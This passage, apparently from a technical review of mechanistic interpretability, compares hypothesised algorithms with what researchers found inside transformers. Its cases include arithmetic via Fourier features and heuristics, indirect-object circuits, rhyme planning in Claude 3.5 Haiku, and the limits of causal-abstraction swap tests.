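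They then compared the weights with theory. Let $z$ record the last eight tokens, and let $W_{\text{th}}$ be the best matrix for predicting the next token from $z$. A linear probe $R$ recovers $z$ from the network's activations $h$. If the network uses the fixed-window method, its own output matrix $W$ should satisfy

$$Wh\approx W_{\text{th}}Rh$$

The two matrices, $W$ and $W_{\text{th}}R$, were nearly identical. The difference between them shrank as the researchers lengthened the window and levelled off at about six tokens. Part of the agreement may arise because both matrices predict the next token well from the same activations, but a poor account of those activations would probably have left a larger difference.

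Pretrained models matched known algorithms less closely. Dai and colleagues compared 12 of them with known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched in every case. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they could read the correct belief about the hidden state from the activations, but replacing the activations in some early layers had no effect on the output. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but replacing the activations failed altogether. Of the candidates they tested in Qwen, the estimate based on a short window of tokens had the strongest effect on predictions overall. They concluded that language models use approximations of this kind rather than optimal step-by-step inference.

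This seems to conflict with Balcells and colleagues, who describe the models as approximating optimal Bayesian prediction, but the results differ less than the conclusions. In the main model they studied, predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses the last three to five tokens, although the activations contained more information than that. Piotrowski's formula also adds up separate contributions that fade with distance. When the weight falls to 55% with each position back, a token eight places back has less than 1% of the current token's weight, so using only recent tokens loses little.

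### Following a long series of shuffles

The networks in the earlier studies of $S_5$ combined two shuffles of five objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of 100 shuffles of either three or five objects and to give the arrangement after each one. Earlier theoretical work suggested three ways a transformer might do this.

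| Scheme | Method | Layers for 100 shuffles | Positions solved as depth increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | Apply one shuffle at a time | About 100 | Same number added per layer |
| Parallel | Combine all shuffles at once | A fixed number | All solved at the same depth |
| Associative | Combine neighbours, then pairs of neighbours, and so on | About 7 | Roughly doubles per layer |

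The associative scheme works because shuffles can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same, so $a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. The parallel scheme is known to work for three objects, but five objects are thought to require more layers for longer sequences.

For each scheme, the researchers worked out what probes and activation patching should show. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel schemes. Some models showed the associative pattern. In others, probes could detect early on whether the total shuffle amounted to an even or odd number of swaps. These models seemed to use this information to rule out half the arrangements and an associative method to choose among the rest. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this combined scheme.

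The absence of the sequential scheme is not very informative for long sequences, since the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers. The choice between the other two schemes was much harder to predict. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different schemes. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly, while Pythia models tended towards the associative scheme if pretrained and the combined one if not. The researchers could also get models to learn the combined scheme by first training them to identify whether the total shuffle was even or odd.

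Li and colleagues point out that their tests give necessary but not sufficient conditions for each scheme, so a different algorithm could produce the same pattern. They also left open how the combined scheme computes the part other than parity.

### How much the agreement is worth

Constructing an algorithm by hand shows only that a transformer could run it. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the transformer needs specific weights to do so, and training might not find them. Researchers have built transformers that run gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method, so the existence of a construction does little to show which one a trained network uses. Similar outputs don't settle the question either, which is one reason researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a candidate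 algorithm's intermediate steps match the network's.

Researchers can also make a match more likely by simplifying the network. Von Oswald and colleagues found the closest agreement with gradient descent after they removed the softmax function. When they put it back, a single attention head could no longer match a gradient step.

Very few wrong theories would match either prediction by luck, because both are exact. The fractal gives each sequence its own place in the triangle, and the gradient construction fixes the weights apart from scale and step size. Both papers also present the theory before the result, whereas Becker-Kahn's convolution argument for Fourier features came after the result.

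| Expectation | Where researchers tested it | Finding | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | One layer of simplified attention | Weights match | Matched |
| Gradient descent explains in-context learning (2022) | Deeper transformers on regression | Predictions improve by layer, but much faster | Partly matched |
| Calculated belief geometry | Small transformers | Present, sometimes only across layers | Matched |
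| Belief geometry also appears in in-context learning (2024) | Six language models | Present for selected processes | Matched |
| None on record for the prediction method | Small transformer on a hidden Markov model | Fixed window of recent tokens | Unanticipated; natural candidate from text prediction |
| None on record for which scheme training finds | Some models that follow shuffles | Associative | Unanticipated; natural candidate from transformer theory |
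| None on record | Other models that follow shuffles | Even or odd first, then associative | Unanticipated |

Three of the four recorded predictions matched. Two of those three, the single gradient step and the first belief geometry, appeared in the same papers as their results. That would normally exclude them, but they are included because the calculations left so little room to adjust the prediction to fit the result, as with the subspace that Jeong and colleagues computed for shuffles. Counting only predictions dated before their results would leave the 2022 hypothesis and the 2024 expectation, one a partial match and the other a match.

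## Tracing computations in pretrained language models

Researchers could work out algorithms for regression and shuffles on paper because those tasks have exact definitions. Pretrained language models learn thousands of behaviours from ordinary text, and most of these have no exact definition. To study one of these behaviours, researchers write many prompts that call for it and trace which parts of the model produce the answer.

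### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Most readers would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

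The researchers chose this task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other effects. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

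| Class | Where it works | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repetition too |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
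| Name-mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The first five classes carry out roughly the expected steps, but sometimes in unexpected ways. To suppress "John", the S-inhibition heads pass on the name, as one would guess, but they also pass on the position of the first "John", which has the larger effect. The induction heads help to supply that position. They usually promote the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which here would be "went". Wang and colleagues call the use of induction heads to supply the position unexpected and didn't investigate how it works.

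The last two classes have no counterpart in the easy algorithm. Two negative heads work against the right answer, and the researchers speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. A researcher who had started with that ablation could easily have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers suggest that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

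The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. The researchers then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found left a gap of 3.09 logits between the two, nearly as large as the effect they were trying to explain. They mostly didn't examine the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

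The circuit did lead to one successful prediction about behaviour. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They concede that someone could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit.

### Years that come later

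Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation here is a number above 32. On average, the total probability the model assigned to sensible continuations was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the other two-digit numbers.

A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP layers use it to raise the logits of later years. This circuit alone preserved 89.5% of the probability gap. In one of these layers, the ten most important neurons together roughly make the comparison, though no single neuron does.

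Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer to how the MLP layers make the comparison. The activations entering these layers are ordered by start year, which a comparison would seem to need, but removing the directions that hold this ordering barely affected the model's performance. The circuit also operates where it shouldn't, so the model still assigns higher probability to later years when a prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started. The researchers place the mechanism between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

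### Addition with waves

Researchers studying addition in language models started with a hypothesis, the Clock algorithm, which had been a surprise when it was found in a small network. It wasn't an obvious hypothesis, because ordinary sums don't wrap around as modular sums do, and Rohin Shah had guessed that networks would add magnitudes instead.

The language models in these studies process each number in 36 + 59 = 95 as a single token, so they don't receive separate digits to add column by column.

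Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of them correctly. They treated each layer's contribution to the logits as a sum of waves across the possible answers. Slow waves raise the logits of all numbers near the right answer, while fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the logits of numbers at regular intervals. For 36 + 59, the slow waves would favour numbers around 95, the wave with period 2 odd numbers, and the wave with period 10 numbers ending in 5.

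The researchers tested whether the model relies on these waves by filtering them out of the attention layers, the MLP layers, or both, and measuring accuracy.

| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors were consistent with this explanation. Without the low-frequency components in the MLP layers, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the high-frequency components from the attention layers instead led to errors of less than 6.

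When Zhou and colleagues trained a model of the same design from scratch on addition alone, it had no strong fast waves. It approximated the answer, was often off by one, and reached 94.4% accuracy. This is close to what Shah had guessed. Starting a smaller model with number embeddings from a text-trained model raised its accuracy from 54% to 100%. The useful waves therefore came from training on text rather than on addition.

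*Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that the representations a model learns from addition alone depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. If an answer takes up several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circular representations form. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation forms depends on the training algorithm. Shah's guess therefore holds for some networks trained only on addition but not others.

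### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. They describe Fourier features in these models as "initially surprising" but sensible, since the last digit of a number repeats every ten. They modelled the activations for a number $a$ as a combination of a straight line and four circles:

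$$B(a)=\Big[a,\;\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\;\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\;\dots\Big],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, hence their name for the representation. For 36 + 59, the Clock adds these angles, in fractions of a full turn:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, ignoring full turns | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
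| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 |

As in the small network, using several circles helps to separate the right answer from its neighbours.

The researchers used patching to test whether GPT-J uses this representation. They ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting the fitted helix, which has nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09.

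In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads moves the helices for the two numbers being added to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the layers get from two helices to one. They hypothesised that the model uses the trigonometric identities from the original Clock account. Without evidence for that step, the case for the Clock is weaker than their title suggests, because the Pizza algorithm also produces a circle for the sum. They acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods these models use at once.

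### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had examined some of the same models one neuron at a time and reached a different conclusion. Its running example is 226 − 68 = 158. In Llama3-8B, one neuron is most active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. Many neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, without any one of them computing the answer alone.

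About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers wrote an automatic procedure to match neurons to types of rule, and it classified 91% of the important neurons. They then removed all the neurons matched to one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

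The researchers had suggested that the model makes mistakes when too few rules apply to a sum, but on average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right. The rules for the wrong sums gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also note that they defined the rule types by looking for patterns that people can recognise. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 and one that follows the rule "the result ends in 5" can look alike on a plot, so whether a researcher reports trigonometry or heuristics depends partly on the terms they use to describe the neuron.

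### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a result ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

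Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, names two methods the model might have used to add numbers, a huge memorised table and the longhand addition taught at school. The model uses neither in full, though the path that finds the last digit works like a small memorised table. When the researchers asked how it had got the sum 95, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1.

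The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

### Whether these accounts conflict

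The four accounts overlap more than you would expect from their titles. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account, part of a circle with period 10 in another, and part of the last-digit path in a third. Similarly, a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 tracks the approximate size of the result, as a low-frequency wave does.

The studies do disagree about which layers do the calculation. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the attention layers mainly determined the last digit, whereas the studies of GPT-J and Llama found that MLP layers do nearly all the calculation. This may be a difference between models or an effect of fine-tuning. A deeper disagreement is about whether the heuristics combine according to some rule, in which case the combination is itself an algorithm.

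The best evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does not use a Clock with 12 hours, which the researchers describe as a natural hypothesis because language models represent the months on a circle.

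They established this by copying ("patching") the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, after which the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114, for uncertain reasons). Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers after patching, even though both lead to March. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month, much as Leela can find a chess move that it doesn't play.

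Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Removing these 28 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output can be represented as an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one pointing to the right answer for that period.

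Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they add numbers systematically. At least in this model, the "bag of heuristics" is more orderly than the name implies. Whether the model uses the trigonometric identities remains unconfirmed. Neurons in Llama multiply two inputs, as the identities require, and on questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through each input. In ordinary addition, however, both inputs to every neuron respond to both numbers. The researchers also didn't examine how the model converts 14 to February.

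Researchers haven't settled on one description of how language models do arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristics account and asks whether the same neurons also handle word problems and code. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) calls the mechanisms "debated" and proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity, which they round imperfectly.

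### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku without starting from a candidate algorithm for each task. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret, in place of the original's MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to others and to the output.

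Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they swapped these for California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

They also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

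The paper states that the researchers "initially hypothesized" that the model would improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's summary states that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" and expected to find a circuit with one path to make the last word rhyme and a parallel path to make it fit the meaning.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model end the line with "habit". Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" from another poem made "green" the likely ending.

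This intervention worked only at the line break, which suggests that the "green" feature does not simply promote the word "green" wherever it is active. If it did, adding it just before the last word should have worked at least as well. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, as when the features for "rabbit" helped produce "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, 70% of cases had the model ending its line with the word the researchers had added.

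That figure measures how often the researchers could impose a plan, not how often the model makes one on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had no plan or their features did not capture it.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, according to the paper, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. The rhyming example, in which the model selects possible rhyme words before writing the line, is good evidence that this model can plan, but it reveals little about how common planning is in the model's other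 writing.

Later studies have tried to define planning more precisely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that a representation of the future word be active early and influence all the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with circuits that resemble those in Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where the model uses it. To identify the places the model uses, it tests whether replacing the activations there with those from a poem that has a different rhyme changes how the line ends. Probing alone can't show use, because a probe could succeed at the line break just because the first line has already fixed the sound.

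### Scoring the language-model cases

| Expectation | Finding | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on record for how GPT-2 picks the indirect object | Finds the repeated name, suppresses it, copies the other | Unanticipated; natural candidate for procedure |
| None on record for which heads do this | Includes negative and backup heads | Unanticipated |
| None on record for greater-than | Heads carry the year and MLP layers raise later ones | Unanticipated |
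| None on record for how pretrained models represent numbers | Fourier features | Unanticipated; natural candidate from modular addition |
| Networks that learn ordinary addition use magnitudes (Shah, 2023) | Some do, others form circles | Partly matched |
| Fourier features are common in pretrained models (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) | Later studies found them widely | Matched |
| Llama adds using circles and trigonometric identities (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) | Circles confirmed, identities not | Partly matched |
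| None on record for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Size and last digit in parallel | Unanticipated; natural candidate from GPT-2-XL |
| None on record for adding months | Ordinary addition, then conversion | Unanticipated; the natural candidate failed |
| Improvised rhymes, recalled afterwards | Planned rhymes in about half of the poems | Unanticipated; recalled expectation contradicted |

Of the three recorded predictions, one matched and two partly matched. All three concern arithmetic, where researchers could base a definite prediction on the small networks. The steps for indirect objects are a natural candidate only in a slightly loose sense, because they come from the task itself rather than from an earlier network.

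The label for rhymes is the most debatable. Two documents report a specific expectation, but both appeared at the same time as the result, so the expectation doesn't meet the rule for a recorded prediction. A reader who trusts the researchers' account would count the expectation as contradicted.

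## Causal tests of candidate algorithms, and how wrong candidates can pass

Most of the language-model studies started from components and worked towards an algorithm. Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and list the intermediate quantities it calculates. They then check whether changing parts of the network has the same effect as changing those quantities in the algorithm. The theory behind this kind of test is causal abstraction.

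### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Four objects come in two pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad \text{answer}=[B_1=B_2]$$

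Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. For the input "circle, circle, star, moon", $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so the answer is no. For "square, star, moon, moon", $B_2$ is 1. If we run the algorithm on the first input but insert $B_2$ from the second, it compares 1 with 1 and the answer becomes yes.

Researchers then do the same to the network by applying activation patching to the part they think holds $B_2$, and check whether the network now outputs yes, as the candidate predicts. The share of swaps in which the network and the candidate give the same output is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that many other interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing, fit into the same theory.

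In a network built by hand, it can be easy to say which part holds a variable. One neuron might compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and another $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. The two are equal only if the first two objects match, so together they hold $B_1$. Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In one trained on the matching task, no group of neurons corresponded to the variables, but directions in the activations did. Researchers find such directions with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation $R$ of the activations and makes the swap in the rotated space:

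$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-M)\circ Rh_{\text{first}} + M\circ Rh_{\text{second}}\big)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the directions assigned to the variable and 0 for all others, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The search adjusts $R$ so that as many swaps as possible give the result the candidate implies. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a rule that connects activations to the candidate's variables.

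### Four ways to check a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount was within the range. It was right 85% of the time.

The researchers wrote down four candidate algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. Alpaca's answers alone therefore couldn't separate them, but the candidates imply different results when a variable's value from one prompt is inserted into another. Suppose the first prompt asks whether 1.50 is between 2.00 and 7.00, and the second asks whether 5.00 is between 3.00 and 8.00. One candidate checks whether the amount is above the lower limit. That is true in the second prompt, and inserting "true" into the first should change its answer to yes, since 1.50 is below 7.00. Another candidate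 measures the amount's distance from the midpoint of the range. Inserting the second prompt's midpoint, 5.50, into the first puts 1.50 even further from the midpoint, so the answer should stay no.

| Candidate | Variable swapped | Best swap score | Score with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
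| Midpoint distance | Middle of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

A score near 0.85 is about as high as one could expect, given how often Alpaca was wrong. Of the four candidates, only the two boundary candidates reached that level. These two are compatible, because the left-boundary candidate doesn't specify how Alpaca checks the upper limit.

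The alignments also held up in new conditions. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Scores were still 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text in front of the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the limits. It is weaker evidence that people can guess what a language model does, because the researchers could test only the algorithms they had thought of, as they acknowledge. If Alpaca had used a fifth method, all four candidates would probably have had mediocre scores.

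### Base digits that a network represents but doesn't pass on

In the Alpaca study, the swaps agreed with a simple account. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, describe a case where probes pointed to an algorithm and swaps did not support it. They trained three small transformers to write a number $N$ in base $B$ and report the digit in position $D$, counting from 0 at the right. There is a formula for this:

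$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

Digit 1 of 300 in base 16 is 2, because 300 divided by 16 is 18.75, which rounds down to 18, and dividing 18 by 16 leaves a remainder of 2. The formula suggests an algorithm with three intermediate quantities: $B^D$, $N/B^D$, and that quotient rounded down.

The networks answered 99.83% of problems correctly on combinations of numbers and bases kept out of training. Linear probes could read all three quantities from the activations at the token for $D$, with $R^2=1.00$ for $B^D$ and 0.96 for the two quotients. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse, with $R^2$ between 0.25 and 0.50. A researcher might reasonably have stopped here and reported that the networks use the formula.

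However, the quotients were already fairly easy to read from the network before training, when its weights were random. Training closed at most a third of the remaining gap to a perfect fit. A random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some combination of its activations can resemble a quotient even though the network hasn't learned to divide.

To see what the networks used, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ token with what they would have read in another prompt. If that token passes on the quotient, swapping in values from a prompt with a different $N$ should change the answer. For instance, if the other prompt had $N$ = 500 instead of 300, the quotient would be 31.25 and the digit 15.

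| Difference between the prompts | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions took only the value of $D$ from that token, although $B^D$ and both quotients could also be read from it. A search for the most important attention routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions mostly separately. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine them. The networks might still carry out the formula there, so the result rules out only one natural place for the algorithm.

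### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Swaps can expose wrong candidates, but some wrong candidates can still pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations would pass in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

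Researchers first looked for circuits in a network that computes XOR. Of all the ways to delete parts of the network, 85 left a circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that agreed with its activations, and found 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms also gave many explanations. The researchers tested just two of the 56 XOR formulas that would fit in the network, and found 159 ways to align them with its neurons that passed every test that swapped activations, with at least one for each formula.

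Many of these explanations describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. That is still a problem for claims about wiring. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. But the two formulas have different steps, so it was also uncertain which procedure the network used.

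XOR is close to a worst case because it has only four possible inputs. A yes-or-no variable can follow only 16 patterns across them, so wrong variables will often agree with right ones by coincidence. Language models can be tested on vastly more inputs, which should make such coincidences rarer. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks on several logic gates at once, since the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Language models are both larger and trained on far more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger in them.

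Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without being the only one. That position is sensible for engineering, but it helps less in deciding whether someone predicted the right algorithm.

### How an alignment can do the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if an alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it.

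Suppose, for example, that a network for XOR turns its inputs $a$ and $b$ into one activation, $h=a+2b$, and outputs 1 if $h$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is correct for XOR even though nothing in the network computes whether both inputs are 1.

The candidate "at least one, but not both" has one intermediate variable, "both". Testing it requires specifying which activation corresponds to, for example, the input (1, 1) with "both" set to 0. No input produces that combination, so an unrestricted map can assign it any unused activation, including one that gives the output the candidate predicts.

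| Input | New value of "both" | Candidate's output | Activation chosen by the map | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The candidate passes every swap, but only because whoever built the map already knew the answers. The same trick works for any other intermediate variable. (A real map would need at least two neurons, to keep "both" apart from everything else, but the argument is the same.)

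The theorem has two main assumptions, one for each half of the trick. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, so that the map can compute the variable's value. For each possible output, each layer must also have some activation that leads to it, so that the map can select that activation. The theorem also assumes that the inputs can be listed, that the candidate's steps can be placed in the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

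In practice, flexible maps could fit even networks that didn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as maps and tried them on untrained models. The swap score exceeded 80% on the matching task with two pairs of objects. It was nearly perfect for randomly initialised Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, where the variable was the order of the names. A researcher who saw only that score would wrongly conclude that these untrained models represented the order of the names.

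### Simple maps, random networks and new inputs

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. A rotation treats all inputs the same way, so it can't send each combination to a convenient activation. Results for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters support this. The most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while linear maps scored well only as it learned the task.

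However, linear maps will miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical circuit that computes whether the first pair of objects matches ($B_1$) and works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without storing whether the second pair matches ($B_2$). The answer is 1 exactly when $B_1=B_2$, so comparing it with $B_1$ recovers $B_2$. With that modest relabelling, the circuit counts as one that compares both pairs. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such cases by how well the description generalises and predicts.

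Testing on new inputs is harder to pass by memorising, because the activations a map has memorised don't help it there. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its score was low. The Alpaca study had included a similar check on a randomly initialised model of the same design. Some alignments in that model scored up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66), but the score fell to zero on new prompts and in a second random model. Comparing with random networks and testing on new inputs both take little work, and together they make the Alpaca result much more convincing than its swap scores alone.

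Even so, a simple map can pass the test on inputs it hasn't seen and still be wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. The model is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but whose output connects to nothing. The map then uses a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activations along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the verb from "is" to "are". The map has only combined two unrelated directions, but the result makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

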